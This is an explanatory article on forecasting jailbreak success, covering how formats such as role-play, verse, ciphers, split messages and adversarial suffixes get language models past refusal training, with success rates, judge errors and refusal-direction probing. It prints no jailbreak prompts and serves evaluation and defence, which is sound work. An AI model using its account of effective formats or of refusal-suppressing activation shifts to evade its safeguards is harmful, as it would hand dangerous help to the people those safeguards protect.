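# Forecasting which jailbreak formats will work on a language model

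## What a jailbreak format is and what a forecast must predict

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks consist of a base request, which is the harmful request stated plainly, and a format, which is the form that request takes in the prompt. Formats include role-play, verse, computer code, rarely used languages and ciphers. Formats are often called wrappers or templates in research papers. A model that refuses a base request in most formats may still answer it in another.

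Testers mostly find out which formats work on a model by trying them. That is expensive, and it cannot cover formats nobody has thought of yet. In forecasting, testers use what they already know about a model to try to predict how it will respond to a format they haven't tried. The evidence can come from the model's responses to older formats or from the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

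### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it to refuse harmful prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with the answers its developers want, which are refusals when the prompts are harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, cites earlier work in which a training mixture with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. A further stage, using reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, scores or compares whole answers and makes the better ones more likely. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used an open recipe with the safety examples in the supervised stage, followed by preference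 optimisation.

It is harder to control what a model learns from this training than the procedure suggests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model learns linguistic cues that go with refusal in the training data, including some harmless ones, and so refuses innocent questions that contain them. For the same reason, a model could plausibly answer a harmful request that lacks the usual cues. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two prompts asked OpenAI's o3 model for exactly the same technical information. The model refused the one that sounded ill-intentioned and answered the neutral one in full.

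*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface form of a harmful request changes the model's output even though the intent stays the same. Its remedy is to train the model to give the reworded request the same refusal as the plain one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently. According to Yuan and colleagues, its reinforcement learning multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score for the answer, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward even if the prompt looked innocent. Safety improved most on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the failures that remained were less severe.

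### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations for why jailbreak formats work, and later papers still rely on them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a format sets harmless-looking style rules that a refusal would break, the model's training to follow instructions favours compliance. Once the model has begun a compliant reply, an abrupt switch to refusal is also an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues checked this explanation by altering the rules. One format that restricted the wording of replies succeeded on 25% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on none when its rules were inverted.

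The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn a skill, such as reading an encoding, that none of its refusal examples involved. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests in one encoded format. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it did not understand them, and 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor relevant answers. A format can therefore fail because the model refuses or because it cannot follow the prompt. In the second case, a more capable successor may be more vulnerable.

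Both ideas have held up reasonably well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its attacks on mismatched generalisation, and *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety tuning on some categories of unfinished prompt made most of the untrained categories more vulnerable. But both ideas are weak forecasting tools, because they suggest where a model might be vulnerable without estimating how often an attack will succeed, and success rates vary a great deal. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one popular role-play format succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently received training against harmful role-play. Someone who did not know about that training could not have predicted the zero from either idea. The two categories also may not correspond to separate mechanisms.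 Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that an internal correction built from one type of jailbreak often blocked other types, across both categories.

The success rates of 2023 are out of date. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed formats, including encodings, ciphers and role-play, on two Anthropic models of 2026. These formats succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Formats in which another model rewrites the request persuasively, or keeps revising it after each refusal, succeeded much more often.

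### The forecasting problem

The quantity to forecast is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a format that a judge labels as harmful compliance. A judge is the person or model that reads a response and decides whether it is a refusal or harmful compliance. Many studies allow several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this version out. For base requests $q_1,\dots,q_n$, up to $K$ responses $y_{i1},\dots,y_{iK}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that outputs 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise,

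$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\right].$$

With $K=1$ this is simply the share of successful attempts.

A tester has a model, its attack success rates on a set of known formats, and a new format in which no one has yet judged the model's responses. The tester may also be able to record the model's internal computations as it processes prompts in the new format. The forecasting task is to predict the new format's attack success rate for a specified set of base requests, judge and number of attempts.

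A forecast must specify how success is judged, because the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four little-used languages and tried them on three models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A stricter judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was, gave 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses had only translated the request back into English. A forecast of 90% would have been nearly right under keyword matching but far too high under the stricter judge.

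The number of attempts matters about as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A format that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Repeated attempts can succeed even without a format. Under the stricter judge, Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 plain base requests when Nguyen and colleagues sampled one response per request, and with half of them when they sampled 100 per request.

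Judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best judge agreed with the humans on 92.3% of responses in one dataset, but it labelled 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. At that error rate, a format that never works would appear to work far more often than the fractions of a percent that Franco measured. Franco's study counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

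### Questions that look similar

Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is different from detecting whether a prompt is harmful. Every prompt in a jailbreak test contains a harmful base request, so a perfect harm detector would flag them all and would not help a tester tell which ones will work.

A tester might also ask whether a jailbreak that worked for one base request will work for another. The answer is useful, but it describes a format someone has already tried. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. The draft severity scale that Anthropic later published scores this breadth separately.

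Carrying a known jailbreak to a new model is called cross-model transfer, and it can fail even between near-identical models. Chang and colleagues trained small models on the same data with the same safety training and changed only the random seed of pretraining. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, estimate a new model's overall susceptibility to known attacks from its answers to a few prompts and the records of other models. A forecast for a new format instead keeps the model fixed. If it is based on the model's record, it depends on cross-format transfer, which is how far success or failure in known formats carries over to a new one on the same model.

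### What a forecaster can measure

A behavioural measure uses only the model's responses, so anyone who can query the model can compute it. An internal measure needs access to the model's workings, which outsiders usually have only when the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned during training.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, called an activation. Ball and colleagues used activations from a middle layer (layer 16 in their smaller models, layer 20 in the larger ones) because earlier work had found high-level meaning there. They took these activations from the last token of the instruction. In the usual design, a token's activation can draw only on the text up to that point, so the last token is the first whose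 activation can reflect the whole prompt.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To forecast jailbreaks, a researcher would train the probe on prompts whose outcomes are known, then score prompts in the new format. The probe might only learn to recognise the old formats, so a fair test keeps every example of one format out of training. Another internal measure is a prompt's position along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. These measures may need refitting for each model, since Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the method of refusal training changes how a model computes refusal.

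### Scoring a forecast

Studies often grade such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random prompt that succeeds as a jailbreak above a random one that fails. For example, two predictors might each score the same five invented prompts, two that succeed and three that fail.

| Prompt | Outcome | Predictor X | Predictor Y |
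|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | succeeds | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | fails | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | fails | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| E | fails | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Two successes (A and B) and three failures (C, D and E) make six pairs. Under predictor X, A scores above all three failures and B scores above D and E but below C, so five pairs are correct and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Under predictor Y, A scores below all three failures and B scores above only C, so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

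Guessing gets 0.5 on average. Giving every prompt the same score gets exactly 0.5 because ties count as half, so the perfect harm detector would get 0.5 here. Predictor Y does worse than guessing because its ranking is reversed. Reversing that ranking would make Y match X, but a forecaster would have to test the new format to learn this, and the forecast was meant to avoid that test.

AUROC also measures only the order of the scores. Dividing all of X's scores by ten lowers their average from 0.54 to 0.054 but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, and the true success rate is still 40%. Good ordering is enough for a tester deciding what to try first, but estimating how often a format will work also requires an average score close to the true success rate.

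### Who needs forecasts, and what errors cost

Developers have to decide whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its own teams, government bodies and private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic shut off access for everyone and restored it on 1 July. By the company's account, the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no capability that weaker public models lacked, so the episode is better evidence that an unexpected jailbreak can disrupt a developer's work than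 that this one caused harm. An overly pessimistic forecast can also cause problems, by delaying a release needlessly or by prompting extra refusal training that makes the model turn away innocent users.

Evaluators have limited testing budgets. Helm and colleagues point out that a full test can take thousands of prompts and must be repeated for every new version or configuration of a system. Franco made almost 47,000 attempts on each model to measure near-zero success rates for fixed formats, and a good forecast would have freed most of that effort for something else. A bad forecast can lead evaluators to miss a real weakness. One-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, so an evaluator might have skipped it on the successor, Fable 5.1, where it succeeded in 7.63%. Part of the increase may be due to Franco using a different model to write the persuasive prompts in the later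 round.

Errors in both directions cause daily problems for operators of filters, the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. After the June report, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent coding and debugging requests. An operator who overestimates how well a new format will work flags more innocent requests for little protection, while one who underestimates it leaves the format unblocked until somebody reports it.

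## How transfer across formats is measured

To find out whether a format makes a model comply, testers change the format and keep everything else the same. They present each base request from a fixed list plainly and then in every format under study. They sample several responses to each version, and a judge labels all of them by the same rules. They then count the requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in each format. The results for one model form a table of requests against formats, and cross-format transfer is a pattern in that table.

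### From base requests to a success rate

The first step is to choose the base requests, and a poor choice can invalidate all the later results. If a model already answers a request without a jailbreak, its answer to the jailbroken version doesn't show that the format works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. The models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of them with no jailbreak. Some of the requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered.

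The next choice is how to combine several responses to the same prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) defines a jailbreak's strength as the average judge score over the sampled responses, and its success as the highest score. The two measures can rank formats differently. Suppose one format has a 10% chance of working on any request at each attempt, while another always works on one request in ten and never on the rest. Both work in 10% of attempts, but after 20 attempts per request, the first has worked at least once on about 88% of requests and the second on 10%.

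For the same reason, the plain version must get as many attempts as the formatted one. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that gave one attack 392 responses per request and its rival only one. The first scored 89% and the second 31%. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they also put plain requests to Llama 2 many times. They collected 50 responses to each of the 160 requests, at a setting that makes the output more random, and for 83% of the requests at least one response was judged a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts. Different judges produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone may account for much of the apparent effect of clever prompts.

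The invented table below shows four requests on one model. "Answered" means that the judge labelled most of the sampled responses as harmful compliance.

| Request | Plain | Role-play | Verse | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answered | answered | answered | not answered |
| 2 | refused | answered | answered | not answered |
| 3 | refused | not answered | answered | answered |
| 4 | refused | not answered | not answered | answered |
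| Raw success rate | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Rate among refused requests | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers request $i$ in plain form and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the same for one of the formats. The two rates are

$$\text{raw}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i,\qquad \text{among refused}=\frac{\sum_i (1-a_i)\,b_i}{\sum_i (1-a_i)}.$$

Role-play and the cipher both have a raw rate of 50%. But one of role-play's two successes is request 1, which the model answers even when asked plainly, so role-play unlocks one of the three refused requests and the cipher unlocks two. The cipher also fails on request 1, perhaps because the model cannot decode it. Subtracting the plain rate from the raw rate would hide this, because it would show only the cipher's net gain of one request, not the two gained and one lost. The two formats also have no successful request in common,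 which a forecaster could not tell from the rates alone.

The raw rate is useful for estimating how much harmful output a format will produce in total. The rate among refused requests isolates what the format adds, but a tester can wrongly credit the format when a model that refused a request once answers it the next time by chance. Running the plain version a second time shows how many refusals turn into answers without the format.

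### Same meaning, different form

A matched comparison also assumes that the formatted request still asks for the same thing. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) built their study, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, around this condition. In it, two inputs count as equivalent if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A model counts as safe across a pair of forms only if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the other. The text set contains 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions that ask for output in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil and deliver the text in one message or several. The image set contains 500 instructions in 13 versions, including plain text, text in one image and text divided among several images.

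Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% of the time when spread over several messages. These averages are close, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, 8.3% worked only in a single message, and the remaining half worked both ways.

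The gap was wider for images, at 16.4% for one image and 28.4% for several. Its direction depended on the model. With the simplest kind of image, dividing the text raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 13% to 37% but lowered it on Gemini 1.5 Flash from 72% to 30%.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the attack success rates are out of date. The scoring was also lenient, because Broomfield and colleagues counted any non-zero harm score in any run as a success. Not every failure was a refusal, since the models properly understood under 3% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions shown as images, compared with about 45% of those given as text.

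Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest matched test of a single format, poetry, in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark, spread evenly over 12 kinds of harm, and had a language model rewrite each one as verse without adding to its content. They sent both versions once to each of 25 models from nine providers, which produced about 60,000 responses. Three judge models voted on each response, and human annotators checked a sample of 600.

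The attack success rate was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. The average covers a huge range:

| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat-v3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| magistral-medium-2506 | 22.92% | 77.19% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 10.15% | 66.73% |
| grok-4 | 16.04% | 34.40% |
| gpt-5 | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when requests were in verse than when they were in prose. Bisconti and colleagues also report a 62% success rate for 20 poems they wrote by hand, but those poems have no prose versions for comparison, so the 43% rate is better evidence of the format's effect.

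These are all raw rates. Without the outcome for each prompt, we can only put limits on how often verse works on requests that were refused in prose. If every prompt that worked in prose also worked in verse, then verse worked on 38% of the prompts that failed in prose (34.99 of 91.92 percentage points). If none of them did, the figure is 47%. For magistral-medium, which complied with far more of the prose prompts, the same calculation gives a range of 70% to 100%. Publishing the paired outcomes would remove this uncertainty.

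The study is also limited because all 1,200 poems came from one rewriting model and one set of instructions, and the rewriting may have slightly changed some meanings. The study did not test which feature of verse, such as metaphor or metre, was responsible, or examine what happens inside the models.

### Held-out format tests

The held-out format test, described earlier as the fair test for probes, works for any predictor. Researchers leave one format out of training, score the predictor on it, and repeat this for each format. With the invented table, a researcher would fit a predictor on the role-play and verse columns and test it on the cipher column.

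A random split is an easier test because it removes individual cells from the table, so the predictor trains on some cipher prompts and is tested on others. From the training prompts it learns to recognise the cipher format and how such prompts usually turn out, information that isn't available when forecasting a new format.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this advantage on a related problem. Fomin trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, so the results don't directly measure which jailbreaks succeed. With random splits, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points, even though all four scored above 0.99 on random splits.

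The likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. After Fomin merged two related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Dataset style may not be the whole explanation. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result, apparently because other features carried the same information, and a large gap remained on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt.

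How strict a held-out test is depends on what counts as a single format. If a researcher holds out one cipher but leaves a similar one in training, the test is fairly easy. Fomin used two datasets of plainly stated harmful requests, and the probe caught 71.1% of the requests when one dataset at a time was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were. For two jailbreak datasets, leaving out both instead of one lowered the detection rate by only one point, so it is hard to guess in advance how much having a similar dataset in training helps.

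Base requests can also leak from training into test data. If a request appears in training in two formats and fails in both, a predictor can learn that the request is difficult without learning anything about formats. That's acceptable if the forecast concerns the same list of requests. To claim that the forecast also works for new requests, researchers have to hold out requests and formats together.

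A held-out test provides less evidence than its number of prompts suggests, because a study with 50,000 prompts in ten formats tests its predictor on only ten new formats. In Fomin's results for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the held-out dataset ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. When accuracy varies this much, an average over a handful of formats is not very reliable.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers often present transfer as a matrix of success rates. Each row is the setting where a set of prompts was developed, and each column is a setting where those prompts were tested. The two settings match on the diagonal. High values off the diagonal suggest transfer, but they can also have a more ordinary cause.

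*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) is a good example, though it measures transfer across defences instead of formats. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. For each safeguard, an automated search with information about that safeguard developed one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. They also ran the search with no safeguard, then tried all 800 prompts against every safeguard and the bare model. Part of their matrix is below. The likelihood filter blocks improbable-looking text, the aggregator takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, and the guard model is a separate classifier.

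| Prompts developed against | Likelihood filter | Aggregator | Guard model | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Aggregator | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Guard model | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No safeguard | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The scores depended much more on the safeguard being scored than on the search that produced the prompts. In the full matrix, the safeguard explained 97.7% of the variance and the search explained 0.7%. Much of that contrast is due to the guard model, but without it the figures were still 66.7% and 8.5%. Prompts did only slightly better against the safeguard they were developed for (0.717 on average, leaving out the guard model) than against the others (0.695).

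The high off-diagonal values reflect weak safeguards rather than attacks that transfer well. Four of the seven safeguards let the bare model's own response through for at least 770 of the 800 prompts, so a prompt developed against one of them worked against another because neither intervened often. The last column shows this, since the likelihood filter's numbers are identical to those for no safeguard. The matrix comes from a single run on one weak model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but it is easy to mistake weak safeguards for successful transfer in any such matrix.

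When transfer is measured across formats, the table's rows can be formats already tried and its columns new ones. Each cell gives the share of requests unlocked by the row's format that the column's format also unlocks. This should be compared with the share of all refused requests that the column's format unlocks. In the invented table, verse unlocks two of the three refused requests, or 67%. The cipher unlocks requests 3 and 4, and verse unlocks only one of those, or 50%. Because this is below verse's overall rate, success with the cipher was no reason to expect success with verse.

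Some requests are also easier than others in every format, which is enough to produce agreement between formats. Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the yes-or-no outcomes for pairs of safeguards and found an average of 0.585 for pairs without the guard model. When they adjusted for how often the bare model had answered each request, the correlation fell by 71%, to 0.171. Two independent runs of the same search on the bare model correlated at only 0.620, so 0.585 was about as much agreement as this experiment could have produced between identical settings. On the more strongly aligned Llama 2, the adjustment removed 34% of the correlation. Comparing formats therefore requires both adjusting for request difficulty and repeating the same format, and comparing models requires similar corrections for noise.

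### When the judge is wrong

All of these numbers depend on the judge's labels. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the rate a tester should expect to measure with one response per request is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison between two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, the true success rate is 50% on each model and the judge is right 80% of the time, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge misses 24% of successes and flags 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it misses 10% and flags 30%. The same problem can arise when comparing two formats on one model. A judge may make different errors on verse or a half-decoded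 cipher than on plain text, and those errors would look like an effect of the format.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. One automated judge had flagged all the responses as harmful. By the audit's counts, humans agreed with the judge on 1,437, or about 22%. (The text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many random variations had the highest success rate before the audit corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

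Mu found higher agreement with humans than the audit did, around 90% for the better judges. One classifier used in both studies agreed with humans on 88.3% of responses in Mu's first dataset, but on as few as 45% in one condition of the audit. Much of the difference probably comes from which responses each study included. Mu's first dataset has many outright refusals, which are easy to label, whereas the audit kept only responses that one judge had already labeled as successes. The audit therefore understates how often judges are right over a whole experiment. But the success rate depends largely on how the hard responses are labeled. In Mu's second dataset, which leaves out refusals, one judge labeled 85.5% of responses correctly, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

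Taking a vote among several judges, as in the poetry study and Franco's tests, removes random errors but not the errors that judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. In the layered-safeguards study, one author labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's labels. Most were responses that were difficult for the grader. The author counted 494 successful attacks, and the grader counted 402. The grader also changed its label in 4.7% of repeated calls on an identical prompt. The audit's correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that humans confirm. This would not catch missed successes, because nobody labelled the responses that the audit's first judge passed as safe. The safest remedy is for people to label a sample from every format,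 including apparent refusals.

### Compliance and usable answers

Many jailbreak success rates measure a model's willingness to comply more than the danger of its answers, because the labelling rules don't separate useful answers from useless ones. The audit's human labellers counted a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. The poetry study's rules also counted compliant engagement with a request.

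Researchers can also use the matched design to measure how a jailbreak affects answer quality, by asking questions with known answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks through 28 jailbreaks and compared each model's accuracy on the jailbroken and plain versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its plain-question accuracy on average. The much stronger Opus 4.6, set to its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly tests recall.

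Ciphers made up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, and the stronger models could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, a format may work better on the stronger model simply because that model can decode it.

Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, so the performance losses they measured apply to a determined attacker and probably understate those a casual attacker would face. Multiple-choice questions are also short. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks.

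## Refusal and harm signals inside the model

If a model's activations at the end of a prompt show whether it is about to refuse, a tester who can read them can check a new jailbreak format without sampling any answers. Most attempts to do this start from the refusal direction.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced this vector in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To compute it, researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at one layer, and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for plainly harmful ones. For $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts,

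$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Each layer has its own version, and researchers normally keep the one that works best.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from models' activations made them answer harmful requests they normally refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. These experiments matter because any two sets of prompts would give some difference in activations, whether or not that difference affected what the model does.

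A prompt's projection onto the refusal direction measures how far its activation lies along that direction:

$$p(\mathbf{a})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.$$

The dot product $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$ is the length of $\mathbf{r}$.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose they had only two, with an average of (1, 1) for harmless prompts and (5, 4) for harmful ones. Then $\mathbf{r}=(4,3)$, which has length 5, so the projection is 0.8 times the first entry plus 0.6 times the second.

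| Prompt | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Average harmful prompt | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| One base request, plain | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| The same request in format A | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| The same request in format B | (2.8, 0.6) | 2.6 |

Both formats lower the projection by 4, from 6.6 to 2.6, which is much closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one. A tester looking only at the projection would guess that the model will comply with both. Format B moves the activation straight back along the refusal direction, while format A moves it back by the same amount and also 3 units sideways. If the sideways movement also affects the answer, the tester's forecast will miss that effect.

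The projection looks useful for forecasting because it takes only one pass through the model per prompt, without generating answers or having a judge grade them. The direction comes from plain prompts, so a tester can have it ready before a jailbreak format is invented.

The experiments that add or remove the direction show that a large artificial change in the projection is enough to change the model's answer, but they don't establish whether the projection works as a forecast. For that, the smaller changes that real formats cause would have to track how often those formats succeed. The tester would also need some formats with known success rates to learn what rate a projection of 2.6 corresponds to on that model.

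### What different jailbreaks have in common

If every jailbreak worked through the same internal mechanism, one measurement could cover formats that nobody has tried. The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Ball and colleagues, who tested 25 types of jailbreak on four open models, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they subtracted the activation for the plain request from the activation for the jailbroken one. They then averaged these differences over requests to get a vector for how that type typically shifts the model's activations.

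They compared these shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The shifts are therefore much more alike than unrelated vectors with thousands of entries, which usually score close to 0, but they still differ considerably. At a cosine of 0.5, the component of one shift along the other accounts for only a quarter of its squared length.

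The part that the shifts have in common affects the model's behaviour. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's shift from the activations while the model answered. On average, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model and the type of shift, even though most of the jailbreaks were of other types. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, and some of the failures it caused were garbled answers. Adding a shift to the activations for a plain harmful request made the model comply in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

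Ball and colleagues computed activation shifts only for effective jailbreaks, so they had no shifts from failed formats for comparison. Failed formats might move the activations in much the same direction, but perhaps not far enough, or with some other change that cancels the effect. A tester who found that a new format's shift resembled the known ones therefore couldn't tell from that alone whether the format would work.

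Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. They built a harmfulness vector in nearly the same way as the refusal direction and measured how much each type of jailbreak reduced an activation's similarity to it. Effective jailbreaks reduced the similarity on most of the models, but the size of the reduction had no clear relation to the success rate. A format that buries the request among poetry-writing tasks was one of the two that reduced the similarity most, yet it succeeded only 30% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A villain-persona format reduced it less but succeeded 97% of the time on that model, so ranking the two formats by this reduction would have put them in the wrong order.

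### Three measurements of adversarial suffixes

The projection does better when the jailbreaks are all of one kind. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), a second study with the same lead author, covers adversarial suffixes. These are strings of apparent nonsense, found by automated search, that make a model answer the request they follow. A suffix found for one request sometimes works on others, and the study examined when this happens. For each of four open models, it used 100 harmful requests and 10,000 suffixes, which gave 990,000 pairs of a request and a suffix found for a different request.

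The study describes each pair with three numbers. Refusal connectivity is the projection of the plain request onto the refusal direction. Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers that projection. Orthogonal shift is the size of the remaining change in the activation, at right angles to the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, refusal connectivity is 6.6 and the push is 4 for both formats, while the orthogonal shift is 3 for format A and 0 for format B. (The study doesn't divide the projection by the length of $\mathbf{r}$, which changes only the units.)

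Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of success from all three numbers. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each number rises by one standard deviation.

| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
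| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Of the measurements, suffix push predicts success most consistently. With the others at their averages, a one standard deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen ($e^{3.05}$) and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift is much harder to use because, although more shift was associated with more success on all four models, the relationship reversed on two of them after controlling for push.

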